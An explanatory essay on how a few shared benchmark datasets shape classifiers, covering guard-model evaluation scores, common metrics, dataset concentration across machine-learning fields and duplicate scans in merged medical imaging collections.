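# How a few shared benchmark datasets shape many classifiers, and when their scores mislead

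## What a benchmark dataset is and what its scores can show

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. It might label a chest X-ray "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", or a message "harmful" or "safe". Developers usually build one by collecting examples that people have already sorted and fitting a model to them, instead of writing rules by hand. A benchmark dataset is a public collection of such labelled examples that many groups use to train, test and compare their models. Most fields rely on only a few of these datasets. This lets laboratories compare their methods directly, but many classifiers also inherit the same examples, including their gaps and labelling decisions.

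A bank that wants to screen what customers type into its chatbot needs a guard model, which is a classifier that labels an AI system's inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. Its engineers might choose the one that ranks first on a public benchmark. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how that choice could turn out. It compares eleven existing guard models on six public sets of prompts. On the OpenAI Moderation set, which holds user prompts from OpenAI's programming interface, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety came first with an F1 score of 80.6. (F1, out of 100, combines how much harm a guard model catches with how few false alarms it raises.) On a new set of prompts about finance, medicine and law, Azure scored 14.1, and on the finance prompts alone it scored 6.0. WildGuard, an open guard model, came eighth on the OpenAI set with 72.0 but scored 84.4 on the specialist prompts.

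The 14.1 is also a benchmark score, so it doesn't establish that Azure fails in banks. Choi and colleagues had a language model write the harmful specialist prompts around technical terms from Wikipedia, aiming for requests whose harm only an expert would notice. Three other language models labelled the prompts, and people with banking experience checked only the financial part. Nobody knows how closely those prompts resemble what the bank's customers type. What the engineers can infer from either number depends on how people build and test classifiers.

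### How a classifier is built

*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical benchmark dataset. Lin and colleagues sampled prompts that visitors had typed into a public demonstration of the chatbot Vicuna over two weeks in spring 2023. Software set aside many prompts that were almost certainly harmless, and four researchers marked the rest as toxic or not. The final dataset has 10,166 prompts, 7.1% of them toxic, which Lin and colleagues split at random into a training half and a testing half.

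In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, until its outputs fit the labels. A large model can fit its training examples very well and still do badly on new ones, so developers hold some examples back. In the textbook procedure, they fit the weights on a training set, compare versions and settings on a validation set, and run the finished model once on a test set. Course slides by mlfoundations (2021) contrast this ideal with common practice, in which researchers download a dataset whose split is already fixed and repeatedly use the same test set.

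Most developers start with a model that somebody has already trained on a large general dataset (pretraining) and train it further on a smaller set for their task (fine-tuning). Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), for example, built WildGuard by fine-tuning the general language model Mistral-7B on 86,759 labelled items. A classifier can therefore depend on a shared dataset even if its developers never opened the files. A "derived classifier" means any classifier built from a shared dataset, whether directly or through pretrained weights, merged data or labels made by another model.

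Most classifiers produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which it counts as "harmful". This choice can greatly change how much a classifier catches. Lin and colleagues found that Perspective, a widely used toxicity scorer, caught 2.7% of the toxic prompts in ToxicChat at the recommended threshold of 0.7. They also used Perspective at a far lower threshold to set aside prompts that were unlikely to need human review. That threshold missed only 1 of 48 toxic prompts in a trial sample, but nearly 40% of the prompts in the first round of collection scored above it and were left for people to review.

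Developers can set the threshold on validation data, as in *PGuard* (2026), but some published scores depend on choices that a user could not have made in advance. The guard model in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) has a strict mode, which treats controversial content as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats it as safe. Its reported average uses whichever mode did better on each benchmark, but a company that installs the model has to choose a mode without knowing the correct labels for the content it will check.

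### What the common measures count

The usual measures all come from one table of counts. The table below shows the counts for an imaginary filter. Its row totals come from *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026), which gives them for the prompts with human labels in the ToxicChat test split.

| | Filter flags it | Filter passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 290 | 72 | 362 |
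| Safe prompts | 125 | 2,366 | 2,491 |
| Total | 415 | 2,438 | 2,853 |

- Prevalence is the share of cases that truly belong to the class the filter is meant to detect: 362 / 2,853, or 12.7%.
- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right: (290 + 2,366) / 2,853, or 93.1%.
- The true-positive rate, also called recall, is the share of harmful prompts that the filter flags: 290 / 362, or 80.1%.
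- The false-positive rate is the share of safe prompts that it flags by mistake: 125 / 2,491, or 5.0%.
- Precision is the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful: 290 / 415, or 69.9%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here comes to 74.6%.

Accuracy makes a filter look better than it is when few prompts are harmful. A filter that passed every prompt in this table would be right 87.3% of the time and catch no harmful prompts. Precision has a different weakness, since it changes with prevalence (the share of prompts that are harmful) even when the filter stays the same. Prevalence depends on how people assemble the test set. It is 12.7% here and 7.1% in ToxicChat as a whole, largely because this split leaves out the prompts that software had set aside as harmless.

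F1 can also mislead. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) points out that HarmBench, one of the public sets in the bank's comparison, contains no safe prompts. A filter that flagged every prompt would therefore raise no false alarms and have an F1 score of 100.

All of these measures except prevalence depend on the threshold, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate across all thresholds. The area under it equals the probability that the classifier gives a randomly drawn harmful prompt a higher number than a randomly drawn safe one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Azure's fall in F1 from 80.6 to 14.1 could come partly from a badly placed threshold rather than from an inability to tell the prompts apart. Choi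 and colleagues report only F1, so readers cannot tell how much of the fall is due to the threshold.

Wagstaff (2012), however, objected in *Machine Learning that Matters* that AUROC averages over thresholds nobody would use, such as those with very high false-positive rates, and weighs both kinds of error equally. Wagstaff also argued more broadly that the same score means different things in different uses. An accuracy of 80% may be good enough for classifying irises, but someone deciding whether to eat a wild mushroom would want 99% or better.

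### Three uses of one dataset

Researchers use a benchmark dataset to train models, to choose between them, and to rank published methods. The textbook chapter *Datasets* distinguishes six roles, but these three shape classifiers most directly. A single dataset often fills all three. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails*, for instance, compares a large and a small base model on ToxicChat and the WildGuard data, and then uses both datasets for training and testing.

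WildGuardMix, the dataset that Rao and colleagues released with their filter, is a fuller example. Its test part began as 1,725 pairs of prompts and responses taken from the same synthetic data as much of the training part. Three annotators then relabelled each pair. On these prompts WildGuard reached an F1 of 88.9, against 78.5 for the best earlier open filter and 12.1 for OpenAI's moderation tool. The 88.9 is a same-source score, because the test and training examples come from the same dataset. On the OpenAI Moderation set, OpenAI's tool scored higher, with 79.0 against WildGuard's 72.1. Rao and colleagues give one likely reason, that developers define harm differently. A filter that correctly follows its own developers' definition can therefore lose points on somebody else's test.

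### From a score to a conclusion

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) uses a framework from psychological testing to analyze what a benchmark score can support. It treats validity as a property of an inference, not of the benchmark. Measurements M on a set of models F support a conclusion I only when combined with assumptions A, written M(F) ∧ A → I. Someone who draws a stronger conclusion must defend more assumptions. Three conclusions are worth distinguishing for a team choosing a classifier.

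The most modest is that the score would hold on fresh examples from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka call this generalization. A test score is an average error over n examples,

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f(xᵢ) is the model's verdict on example i, yᵢ is the label and ℓ measures the mismatch. The quantity of interest is the expected error R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)] over the whole source from which the examples came. The average is a good estimate of it if the test data are independent of the model, if they are independent draws from one distribution, and if there are enough of them. The last condition is easy to check. With 362 harmful prompts, a measured true-positive rate of 80% has a standard error of about √(0.8 × 0.2 / 362), or 2.1 percentage points, so the true figure plausibly lies anywhere from 76% to 84%. Independence is harder to vouch for once researchers have consulted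 the same test set for years. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that milder violations need not ruin the estimate, though they can widen its margin of error.

The bank's customers are the target population, meaning the cases that a classifier will meet in actual use. Applying a benchmark result to them requires further assumptions that no formula supplies. In Freiesleben and Zezulka's scheme, performance has to stay stable when the data and the exact task change, the labels have to capture what the user means by the category, and the metric has to reflect what counts as doing well. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) similarly says that the task should match its real use and the dataset should represent what the system will encounter in production. When the match is poor, performance can drop sharply. Lin and colleagues trained one model, RoBERTa, on several datasets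 and tested each version on ToxicChat. The version trained on Jigsaw, a popular set of online comments, reached an F1 of 28.4, compared with 72.1 for the version trained on ToxicChat itself. People who post comments state their views, whereas chatbot users ask questions and give instructions, so toxicity looks different in the two places.

A team may care only about the ranking. It may not matter whether its filter scores 80 or 60 in use, so long as no available rival would do better. The ranking can hold on new cases even if every model scores lower, provided some do not drop so much more than others that the order changes. The order must also not depend on which test cases happened to be chosen. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a competition in which 160 submitted models predicted how teenagers' lives had turned out. When the organisers resampled the test data, the winner for school grades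 changed more than half the time. Azure's lead also looks fragile, because the top four filters on the OpenAI Moderation set lie within 1.6 points of one another, on fewer than 1,700 prompts. The bank's engineers could reasonably say that Azure belongs to the leading group on prompts of that kind, but the data do not show that it is the best.

There is good evidence that model rankings on image benchmarks carry over to new test sets. When researchers built such sets, scores dropped sharply, but the order of the models mostly held. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls rankings the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks. It also warns that this stability does not extend to the many-task benchmarks now used for language models. The guard model results are another reason for caution, since Azure and WildGuard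 swap ranks between the OpenAI prompts and the specialist ones.

### From the UCI archive to guard models

Shared test data became the norm in the late 1980s. The US defence research agency DARPA, dissatisfied with promises it could not check, began to judge the speech-recognition projects it funded by their results on common datasets. In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, put a collection of small datasets online, and it grew into the UCI Machine Learning Repository. Researchers quickly adopted it because they could compare their results with earlier ones on the same tasks. Wagstaff found that 37% of the experimental papers at a leading conference in 2011 still used UCI data.

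MNIST followed in 1998, with 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. Its history, as described in *Datasets*, shows how the way data is split can change what a test measures. In the original government data, the training digits came from Census Bureau employees and the test digits from high-school students. MNIST's creators mixed the two groups and split them again, so classifiers were no longer tested on a different population from the one they were trained on.

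ImageNet, released in 2009, was much larger than earlier datasets. Its yearly competition used 1,000 categories, including 118 dog breeds, and the best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. Practitioners rarely needed a classifier for those categories, but they used ImageNet for pretraining, so it influenced systems with quite different purposes.

The public datasets for guard models are newer. The OpenAI Moderation set, ToxicChat and BeaverTails were all available by 2023, and WildGuardMix followed in 2024. They are already standard. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) presents a new benchmark of 32,460 examples, all drawn from nine existing datasets, including these four. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (November 2026) tested AI safety judges on four datasets, including OpenAI Moderation and BeaverTails.

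## Why research fields settle on a few datasets

Guard-model researchers quickly settled on the OpenAI Moderation set, ToxicChat and BeaverTails, within about three years of their release. Many other fields have also settled on a few datasets. Each research group picks the dataset that suits its next paper, and these separate choices create a standard that nobody planned.

### How a dataset becomes the standard

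Research fields start to share datasets because new ones are expensive to make. Somebody has to collect the examples, find people to label them and check the result. The sociologist Bernard Koch, interviewed in AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), said that a really good dataset can cost millions of dollars. Koch added that few institutions have the raw material, such as the driving logs needed for self-driving car research. Most groups therefore use data they can download. *Navigating the landscape of multimodal AI in medicine* (2024), a review of medical systems that combine several kinds of data, found that the number of models for a given organ and data type correlated strongly with the availability of public data.

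A new line of research often has no dataset of its own, so its first papers take a familiar one from a neighbouring topic. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 517 papers on software that suggests films, products and the like. Researchers who study federated recommendation, in which each person's data stay on that person's device, mostly test on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings that wasn't designed for this purpose. Researchers quickly adopt purpose-built datasets where they exist, and two of these, YooChoose and Diginetica, dominate work on recommending from a single browsing session. Recommendation with large language models is a newer topic, and no dataset leads there yet.

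Once a few papers have reported scores on a dataset, the next group has a strong reason to use it too, because on any other data it would have to rerun every rival method to show that its own is better. Even if it did, reviewers, the researchers who advise a journal or conference on what to publish, might still want the familiar scores. Koch told AIhub that a researcher may know of a more suitable dataset and still need the widely recognised one to give the paper legitimacy. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) adds that the need for record scores on established benchmarks can be a barrier to new ideas. Its evidence on this point is a 2018 article in *Wired* rather than a count of accepted and rejected papers, so it is unclear how much reviewers' expectations matter.

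Researchers may keep using a faulty dataset because it lets them compare their results with earlier work. German Credit, a set of bank customers to sort into good and bad credit risks, dates from 1994. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) reports that its documentation in the UCI archive gives the wrong codes for eight variables, so that customers who rented their homes appear as owners. A researcher reconstructed the correct codes from old papers and donated a corrected version in 2019. Even so, *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) finds that research on algorithmic fairness still centres on German Credit and two other datasets with known faults, Adult (census records) and COMPAS (criminal defendants). *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) counted 48 studies that used Adult, 37 that used German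 Credit and 30 that used COMPAS.

A successful dataset also raises its makers' standing, which may help their next dataset. Koch and colleagues suggest a "Matthew effect", in which already prominent benchmarks and institutions gain still more prominence. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) provides the best available test of this, but it compared only 20 popular and 20 little-used datasets, all with first results from 2018. Half of the popular datasets had a first or last author from a leading company or university, compared with 20% of the others. Popular datasets were also more likely to have their own leaderboard, a public table of the best scores (35% against none). However, Ott and colleagues tested seven attributes, and the difference in institutions (p = 0.024) would not be statistically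 significant after a standard correction for that many tests. Even if the difference is real, leading institutions may attract users by reputation or may make better datasets.

Most dataset makers get no such reward. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 studies by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, links poor documentation partly to the low status of dataset work among machine learning researchers, who value new models more. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) found that papers presenting safety benchmarks for language models drew more stars on the code-sharing site GitHub than comparable papers, but did no better on three other measures of adoption. Building a rival dataset therefore takes a lot of work for an uncertain reward, while a better score on the existing one is easier to publish.

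### The case for concentration

A shared dataset lowers the cost of entering a field. Once a wealthy institution has paid to collect and label the data, a student anywhere can test an idea on the same examples as everyone else, though training a large model is still expensive, as Koch and colleagues acknowledge. Longjohn and colleagues add that a well-studied dataset is useful as a sanity check for a new method, as teaching material, and as a first test before anyone tries a system in an expensive or high-stakes setting.

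The common measure may matter even more. Koch guessed in the interview that for some tasks perhaps only five graduate students could read a paper and its code closely enough to judge the contribution. The rest of the field can judge the work roughly by its score on a dataset that everybody knows. Koch and colleagues argue that this let machine learning rely less on slower checks, such as peer review and theoretical agreement, and contributed to its rapid progress. The argument is credible, though nobody can measure how much slower progress would have been without benchmarks.

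Research on satellite images has not settled on a few datasets, so it offers a rough comparison. In *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) audited 152 papers on general-purpose models for tasks such as mapping crops and floods. The papers used 401 different benchmarks. The three most popular accounted for only 10.6% of all evaluations, and 35% of the papers with usable data tested on none of the top ten. Corley and colleagues conclude that nobody can say which model is best. A disaster agency choosing among these models would find that most had never been tested on the same benchmark.

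Sharing a dataset does not by itself make scores comparable. Corley and colleagues also found 252 cases in which at least two papers reported a score for what looked like the same model, benchmark and test procedure. Most of the scores agreed closely, but in 47 cases they differed by at least five points. One model, CROMA, scored 30.1 out of 100 on a dataset of cashew plantations in one paper and 62.2 in another. The papers did not give enough detail to explain the gap.

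A field can rely on too few benchmarks or spread its work across too many. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe an argument that a single dominant benchmark favours methods that already suit its quirks, while having many lets researchers report the ones on which their model happens to do well. Ott and colleagues likewise suggest that fewer, better benchmarks, each covering several abilities, might be preferable to many that hardly anyone uses.

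### Measuring concentration

The usual measure of concentration is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to describe inequality of income. Let xᵢ be the number of times that papers use dataset i, and n the number of datasets. Then

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n Σⱼ xⱼ).

The numerator adds up the differences in how often papers use each dataset, over all pairs of datasets, and the denominator scales the sum. If papers use every dataset equally often, G is 0. The closer G is to 1, the more the uses are concentrated on a few datasets.

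Suppose a field has four datasets, with 70, 20, 6 and 4 uses. The six pairs differ by 50, 64, 66, 14, 16 and 2, which sum to 212. The formula counts each pair twice, which gives 424, and the denominator is 2 × 4 × 100 = 800. G is therefore 424 / 800, or 0.53. With four datasets, G cannot exceed 0.75, even if one of them has all the uses. Koch and colleagues correct for this by multiplying G by n / (n − 1), here 4/3, which raises it to 0.71.

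One problem with using the Gini coefficient to compare fields is that it measures inequality, not the leading dataset's share. If the imaginary field had two datasets at each level of use, eight in all, the uncorrected Gini would stay at 0.53 while the leading dataset's share fell from 70% to 35%. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of model downloads, points out that the Herfindahl–Hirschman index puts more weight on the leaders. This index, the sum of the squared shares, would fall from 0.54 to 0.27.

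The result also depends on whether the count includes datasets that nobody used. Adding one unused dataset to the original four raises the uncorrected Gini from 0.53 to 0.62, even though researchers still use the same datasets as before.

### Machine learning from 2015 to 2020

The widest measurement comes from Koch and colleagues, who downloaded the records of Papers With Code in June 2021. This website linked papers to the datasets they used and the tasks they addressed, such as face recognition or sentiment analysis. Volunteers entered much of the information by hand, and software at Facebook AI Research found more papers by keyword. Koch and colleagues studied the 133 largest broad tasks, which covered 26,691 papers and 49,008 usages of 2,063 datasets. A paper that used three datasets counts as three usages.

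Koch and colleagues calculated the corrected Gini coefficient for each task and year, leaving out tasks with fewer than ten papers. By 2020 the median task had a coefficient of 0.60. A task's size and age can affect the coefficient, so they fitted a statistical model that held both constant and estimated a rise of 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. Concentration rose more slowly in language research than elsewhere, but the size and even the direction of the trend there depended on how they set up the model.

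The rise in the Gini coefficient is better evidence of concentration than its level. A coefficient of 0.60 is not far above the 0.51 that Corley and colleagues calculated for satellite-image research, where the leading benchmarks have a small share. The upward trend held when Koch and colleagues replaced the Gini with an entropy-based measure, and when they included smaller tasks, except for the very smallest.

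Gaps in Papers With Code's records could still have influenced the trend. The website held 58.9% of the papers from ten leading conferences. Its coverage grew from 38.9% of papers published in 2015 to 68.8% of those published in 2020, over the same years that measured concentration grew. The missing papers were mostly little cited, since the recorded ones received at least 86% of all citations in every year. Koch and colleagues also warn that volunteers' task labels can be subjective, and that some datasets may be missing from the records of the papers the website did include.

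A separate part of the study covered 43,140 dataset usages from 26,535 papers and credited each dataset to the institution of its last author. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the usages. With looser rules for what counts as a usage, the number fell to nine, led by Princeton, Stanford and Microsoft. Most of these institutions owed their position to one or two datasets, Koch told AIhub. Koch and colleagues worry that a few wealthy and mostly Western institutions can therefore influence which problems the whole field works on, but they say that proving this was beyond the scope of their study.

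Ott and colleagues counted papers per dataset in a later copy of the same records, from July 2022. The top 10% of language datasets and the top 5% of vision datasets each had as many papers as all the remaining datasets in their area. Only about half of the 3,765 benchmarks in the study had results from three or more points in time.

Some of this unevenness seems to arise because older datasets have had longer to collect papers. When Ott and colleagues looked only at datasets whose first results dated from 2018, the concentration was lower, but the top 22% of language datasets and 21% of vision datasets still matched the rest combined. These figures share the weaknesses of Papers With Code. From a sample of 365 papers, Ott and colleagues estimated that the website held about a third of all record-setting results, but the estimate is rough because only 14 of those papers contained such a result.

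### Datasets borrowed from other tasks

Researchers sometimes rely on datasets made for other tasks. For each task, Koch and colleagues compared how many papers used datasets made for that task with how many used datasets from other tasks. They also calculated what share of the distinct datasets in use had been made for the task. The table gives the figures for the median task in each area. "Methods" covers general techniques, such as adapting a model from one kind of data to another.

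| Area | Use of borrowed datasets | Datasets made for the task |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Computer vision | 71.9% | 53.3% |
| Methods | 74.1% | 52.6% |
| Language | 27.4% | 76.0% |

Most research communities, then, create most of their datasets themselves but use borrowed ones more often. This fits the explanation that researchers choose datasets for comparability and legitimacy, because a shortage of suitable datasets would not explain why they pass over the ones they have. In image generation, an extreme case, only 7.49% of papers tested on datasets made for that task, and only one of the leading datasets, the face collection FFHQ, was made for it.

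Koch and colleagues could not explain why language researchers borrow so much less. They suggest that text may be easier to obtain and label, or that larger communities may be more cohesive. They had too little data to show whether borrowing had grown over time.

The vision figure is a median across communities, and it counts papers, not datasets. It measures borrowing between tasks, which may be as closely related as recognising objects and generating images. Later writers have overstated it, including Eriksson and colleagues, who write that more than 70% of the datasets in prominent computer vision papers come from other "domains".

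Borrowing can be useful, and Koch and colleagues credit shared datasets with much of the field's progress in methods. Their data combine cases where researchers add new labels to an old dataset to fit a new task with cases where they use it unchanged. Using a dataset unchanged carries a greater risk that its examples suit the old task better than the new one.

### The face-recognition datasets

Face recognition shows what can be at stake when a field has few datasets. Koch and colleagues list eight leading face recognition datasets. Two, MegaFace and MS-Celeb-1M, had been retracted by the time they wrote. MS-Celeb-1M was retracted over serious ethical violations in a dispute about privacy. Four of the eight, including MS-Celeb-1M, were funded only by corporations, the US military or the Chinese government. These four accounted for 33.69% of the usages.

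Many of the eight also contain significant racial and gender biases, according to Koch and colleagues, and police forces use face recognition on populations that the standard datasets represent poorly. The study did not test whether any particular police system had inherited a bias from these data. Koch said in the interview that it gauged the extent of the risks and did not look at whether the harms were occurring.

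### What has changed since 2020

Researchers can't easily extend these measurements to the present because Meta, Facebook's parent company, shut down Papers With Code in July 2025. According to Codesota's *Papers with Code* (2026), a page on a rival site, the leaderboards are gone and the old address leads to a list of trending papers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. Coursera notes that the archived data are still public, so researchers can recheck the old results. No newer field-wide figure comparable to the median of 0.60 appears to exist.

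*Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) comes closest in breadth, with papers from 22 conferences between 2020 and 2025. It found that use of ImageNet peaked in 2022, while the share of papers about benchmarks rose, especially after that year. Neither trend shows whether research has become more or less concentrated on a few datasets, because researchers may have moved from ImageNet to another popular dataset, and new benchmarks can add to concentration if most of them are ignored.

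More recent download counts from Hugging Face show concentration by language. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports that English-language datasets made up 79.4% of all dataset downloads to date, and 67.6% of those in a 30-day period in November 2025. These figures reveal little about individual datasets, and downloads are a noisy measure of use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that outdated automatic software inflates download counts for models by repeatedly loading them, and the same could happen with datasets.

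Studies of single fields give firmer but patchy evidence. Cohen and Marcireau (2026), in *LAND*, examined 423 datasets for neuromorphic engineering, which builds sensors and computers modelled on the nervous system. The Gini coefficient of yearly citations had slowly risen to 0.65 by 2025, its highest value, and the median paper cited a single dataset. Including datasets with no citations in a given year raises the coefficient, so the 0.65 figure doesn't show that this field is more concentrated than the median task of 2020. Papers may also cite a dataset without using it.

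In recommender systems, Mancino and colleagues counted 1,497 usages of 270 datasets in papers published up to 2024. A few datasets dominated, and 46.1% of the datasets appeared in only one paper. Some of the neglected datasets were private or had dead links, so availability as well as interest affects which datasets researchers use. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026), a review of research on educational data, also found that relatively few datasets recur very often, but use across the field is spread out, with 286 usages of 172 datasets.

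Nobody seems to have calculated a coefficient for guard models, but the same datasets recur across papers. *AprielGuard* (2025) reports results on BeaverTails, ToxicChat and the OpenAI Moderation set. So does *EGS* (2026), which presents a guard model for education and adds two education-specific tests. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025), about a filter for the gaming platform Roblox, uses BeaverTails and the WildGuard test set. Developers draw on the same pool for training. *ThinkGuard* (2025) takes most of its training data from BeaverTails, and *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) trains on WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0, a dataset from the chip maker Nvidia. Many other datasets are available, but *SafetyPrompts* (2024), a review of open safety datasets, found that evaluations of language models used only a small fraction of them.

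Medicine is harder to summarise because much of its data never becomes public. In the review of multimodal systems, 61% of data sources came from public portals. The Cancer Genome Atlas supplied 14%, and a research project on Alzheimer's disease another 8%. *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide* (2026), which covers healthcare AI more broadly, found that private datasets dominated in every year, and that the hospital records in MIMIC were the most common public choice. Papers that mentioned public datasets also had more citations on average. That gives researchers another reason to choose public data, although the correlation doesn't show that using it caused the extra citations. Counting datasets by name may also understate how much data medical researchers share, since *Dataset Collections* (2026) found widespread reuse of the same material across public sets of 3D medical images.

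## How one dataset spreads into other datasets and models

A classifier's developer may inherit a dataset as a renamed copy, as part of a larger collection, through the weights of a pretrained model, or through labels that another model assigned. What the developer inherits depends on the route, but part of the provenance (the record of where the examples and labels came from and how people changed them) tends to be lost on every route.

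### Copies and withdrawn datasets

Anyone can download a public dataset, convert or crop the files, and upload the result under a new name. The copy keeps the examples and labels, including any mistakes, but often loses the documentation. In *Copycats*, Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues (2024) studied medical images on Kaggle and Hugging Face, where any user can post data. They found duplicates, vague licences, missing metadata and a lack of permanent identifiers that would let a user trace a copy to its original.

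Even official releases can share material under different names. *Dataset Collections* points out that LiTS, a set of liver scans, overlaps with a dataset released as MSD03. A team that trained on one and tested on the other could easily believe the two were independent.

Correcting a dataset does not correct existing copies of it. A researcher donated a corrected version of German Credit in 2019, but the files people had already downloaded kept the wrong codes.

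Withdrawing a dataset ends its official distribution but doesn't stop people from using it. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) analysed nearly 1,000 papers that cite three face and person recognition datasets. The makers of two of these, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, had taken them down in 2019. Researchers went on using both, including the photographs of people's faces in MS-Celeb-1M, partly through datasets that others had derived from them. Models trained before the withdrawal also stayed in circulation.

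### Merged collections

Medical researchers have good reason to merge datasets, because most public ones hold only thousands of images, while developers of general image models can train on billions. In *Project Imaging-X*, Tang, Deng and colleagues (2026) catalogued more than 1,000 open medical imaging datasets and recommend combining those that share a type of scan or a task. They also built a website that automates much of the work. But they warn that merging datasets without an overview of what exists can reinforce biases in the available data.

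Collections that combine scans from existing datasets have grown quickly. AbdomenCT-1K, released in 2020, combined about 1,000 scans from six datasets, and FOMO300k had about 300,000 scans by 2025. A developer who trains on such a collection inherits its scans, sometimes their labels, and any imbalance between hospitals, scanners or groups of patients. If the same scans from one hospital enter through three source datasets, they count three times in training.

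The developer often can't find out where each scan came from. *Dataset Collections* lists twelve earlier collections and rates the provenance of ten of them as "limited". The other two, CADS and OpenMind, preserve provenance through filenames. The makers of two of the twelve did not publish which datasets they had combined.

A directed graph makes the problem easier to follow. Each dataset is a point, and an arrow runs from one dataset to another that took material from it. *Dataset Collections* describes these links among sets of abdominal CT scans:

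- LiTS → AbdomenCT-1K
- LiTS → CT-ORG
- AbdomenCT-1K → AbdomenAtlas 1.1
- CT-ORG → AbdomenAtlas 1.1
- AbdomenCT-1K → CADS

A liver scan from LiTS can reach AbdomenAtlas 1.1 through AbdomenCT-1K and separately through CT-ORG, so the same patient may appear there twice. The scan can also reach CADS through AbdomenCT-1K. A model trained on AbdomenAtlas 1.1 and tested on CADS may therefore be tested on a scan from its training data, even though neither collection was made from the other.

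To check any two datasets, list everything upstream of each. Let A(v) be the set containing dataset v and every dataset from which the arrows lead to v. With these five links,

A(AbdomenAtlas 1.1) = {AbdomenAtlas 1.1, AbdomenCT-1K, CT-ORG, LiTS},

A(CADS) = {CADS, AbdomenCT-1K, LiTS}.

The two sets have AbdomenCT-1K and LiTS in common, so the collections may share scans. They may not, if the makers of a collection took only part of a source or removed duplicates. The check works only if the graph is complete. Somebody who knew only each collection's direct sources would see that AbdomenAtlas 1.1 and CADS both use AbdomenCT-1K, but would miss the overlap between CADS and CT-ORG, which share only LiTS.

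Scans that appear in both the training and test data can raise a model's test score without improving the model. Suppose a model is right on 80% of new scans and 98% of the scans it trained on. If a fifth of the test scans were in its training data, its measured accuracy would be 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 98%, or 83.6%.

### Duplicates among 565,000 medical scans

*Dataset Collections*, written mostly by researchers at the German Cancer Research Center, measures how common such overlaps are. It covers 564,885 three-dimensional images from 1,034 public datasets, on sites including Kaggle, Hugging Face and The Cancer Imaging Archive. Of these datasets, 782 came from OpenNeuro, an archive of brain data. The paper counts those as one dataset in its comparisons, which leaves 253.

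The researchers looked for copies with perceptual hashing, which gives similar images similar codes. An ordinary file checksum would miss many copies, since it changes completely if somebody converts the file or edits one line of its metadata. The researchers shrank each scan to a grid of 16 × 16 × 16 points, then wrote 1 for each point above the median brightness and 0 for each point below it, which gave a code of 4,096 digits. Two scans counted as a match if their Hamming distance, the number of digits at which their codes differ, was 100 or less (about 2.4% of the digits).

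This method can recognise a copy with altered contrast but miss one that is flipped, rotated or cropped. For example, an image with four points of brightness 10, 40, 20 and 90 has a median of 30 and the code 0101. Doubling the brightness of every point also doubles the median, so the code stays the same. Flipping the image changes the code to 1010, which differs at every position.

The researchers found 56,051 duplicate pairs by hashing, 44,727 of them with identical codes. They found another 62,436 by adapting the method to particular datasets and tracing overlaps by hand. A single automatic pass would have missed these additional pairs, which make up more than half of the 118,487 known pairs.

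There are more pairs than duplicated images because a scan that appears five times makes ten pairs. At least one duplicate was found for 64,888 images. Removing the extra copies would delete 40,635 images (7.2%) and leave 524,250.

A loss of 7.2% seems modest for training, and nearly nine in ten images had no known duplicate. The risk to testing is greater because the overlaps involve so many datasets. Of the 253 datasets, 136 shared images with another, and 107 belonged to one connected cluster. That cluster includes LiTS, KiTS and AMOS, among the most widely reused sets of abdominal scans. A developer who picks a well-known dataset as an independent test is quite likely to pick one that shares images with other datasets.

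The true number of duplicates is probably higher. The researchers checked 5,000 pairs by eye, each made up of an image and its closest match. Of the 1,000 pairs the method had flagged, 989 were real duplicates, but so were 974 of the 4,000 it had not flagged. Many of those 974 were different reconstructions or contrast phases of the same scan. They can still compromise a test because they show the same patient, even though the images are not identical. The study did not measure how overlap affects any model's score, and a cluster of 107 datasets is not evidence of how many images any two of them share.

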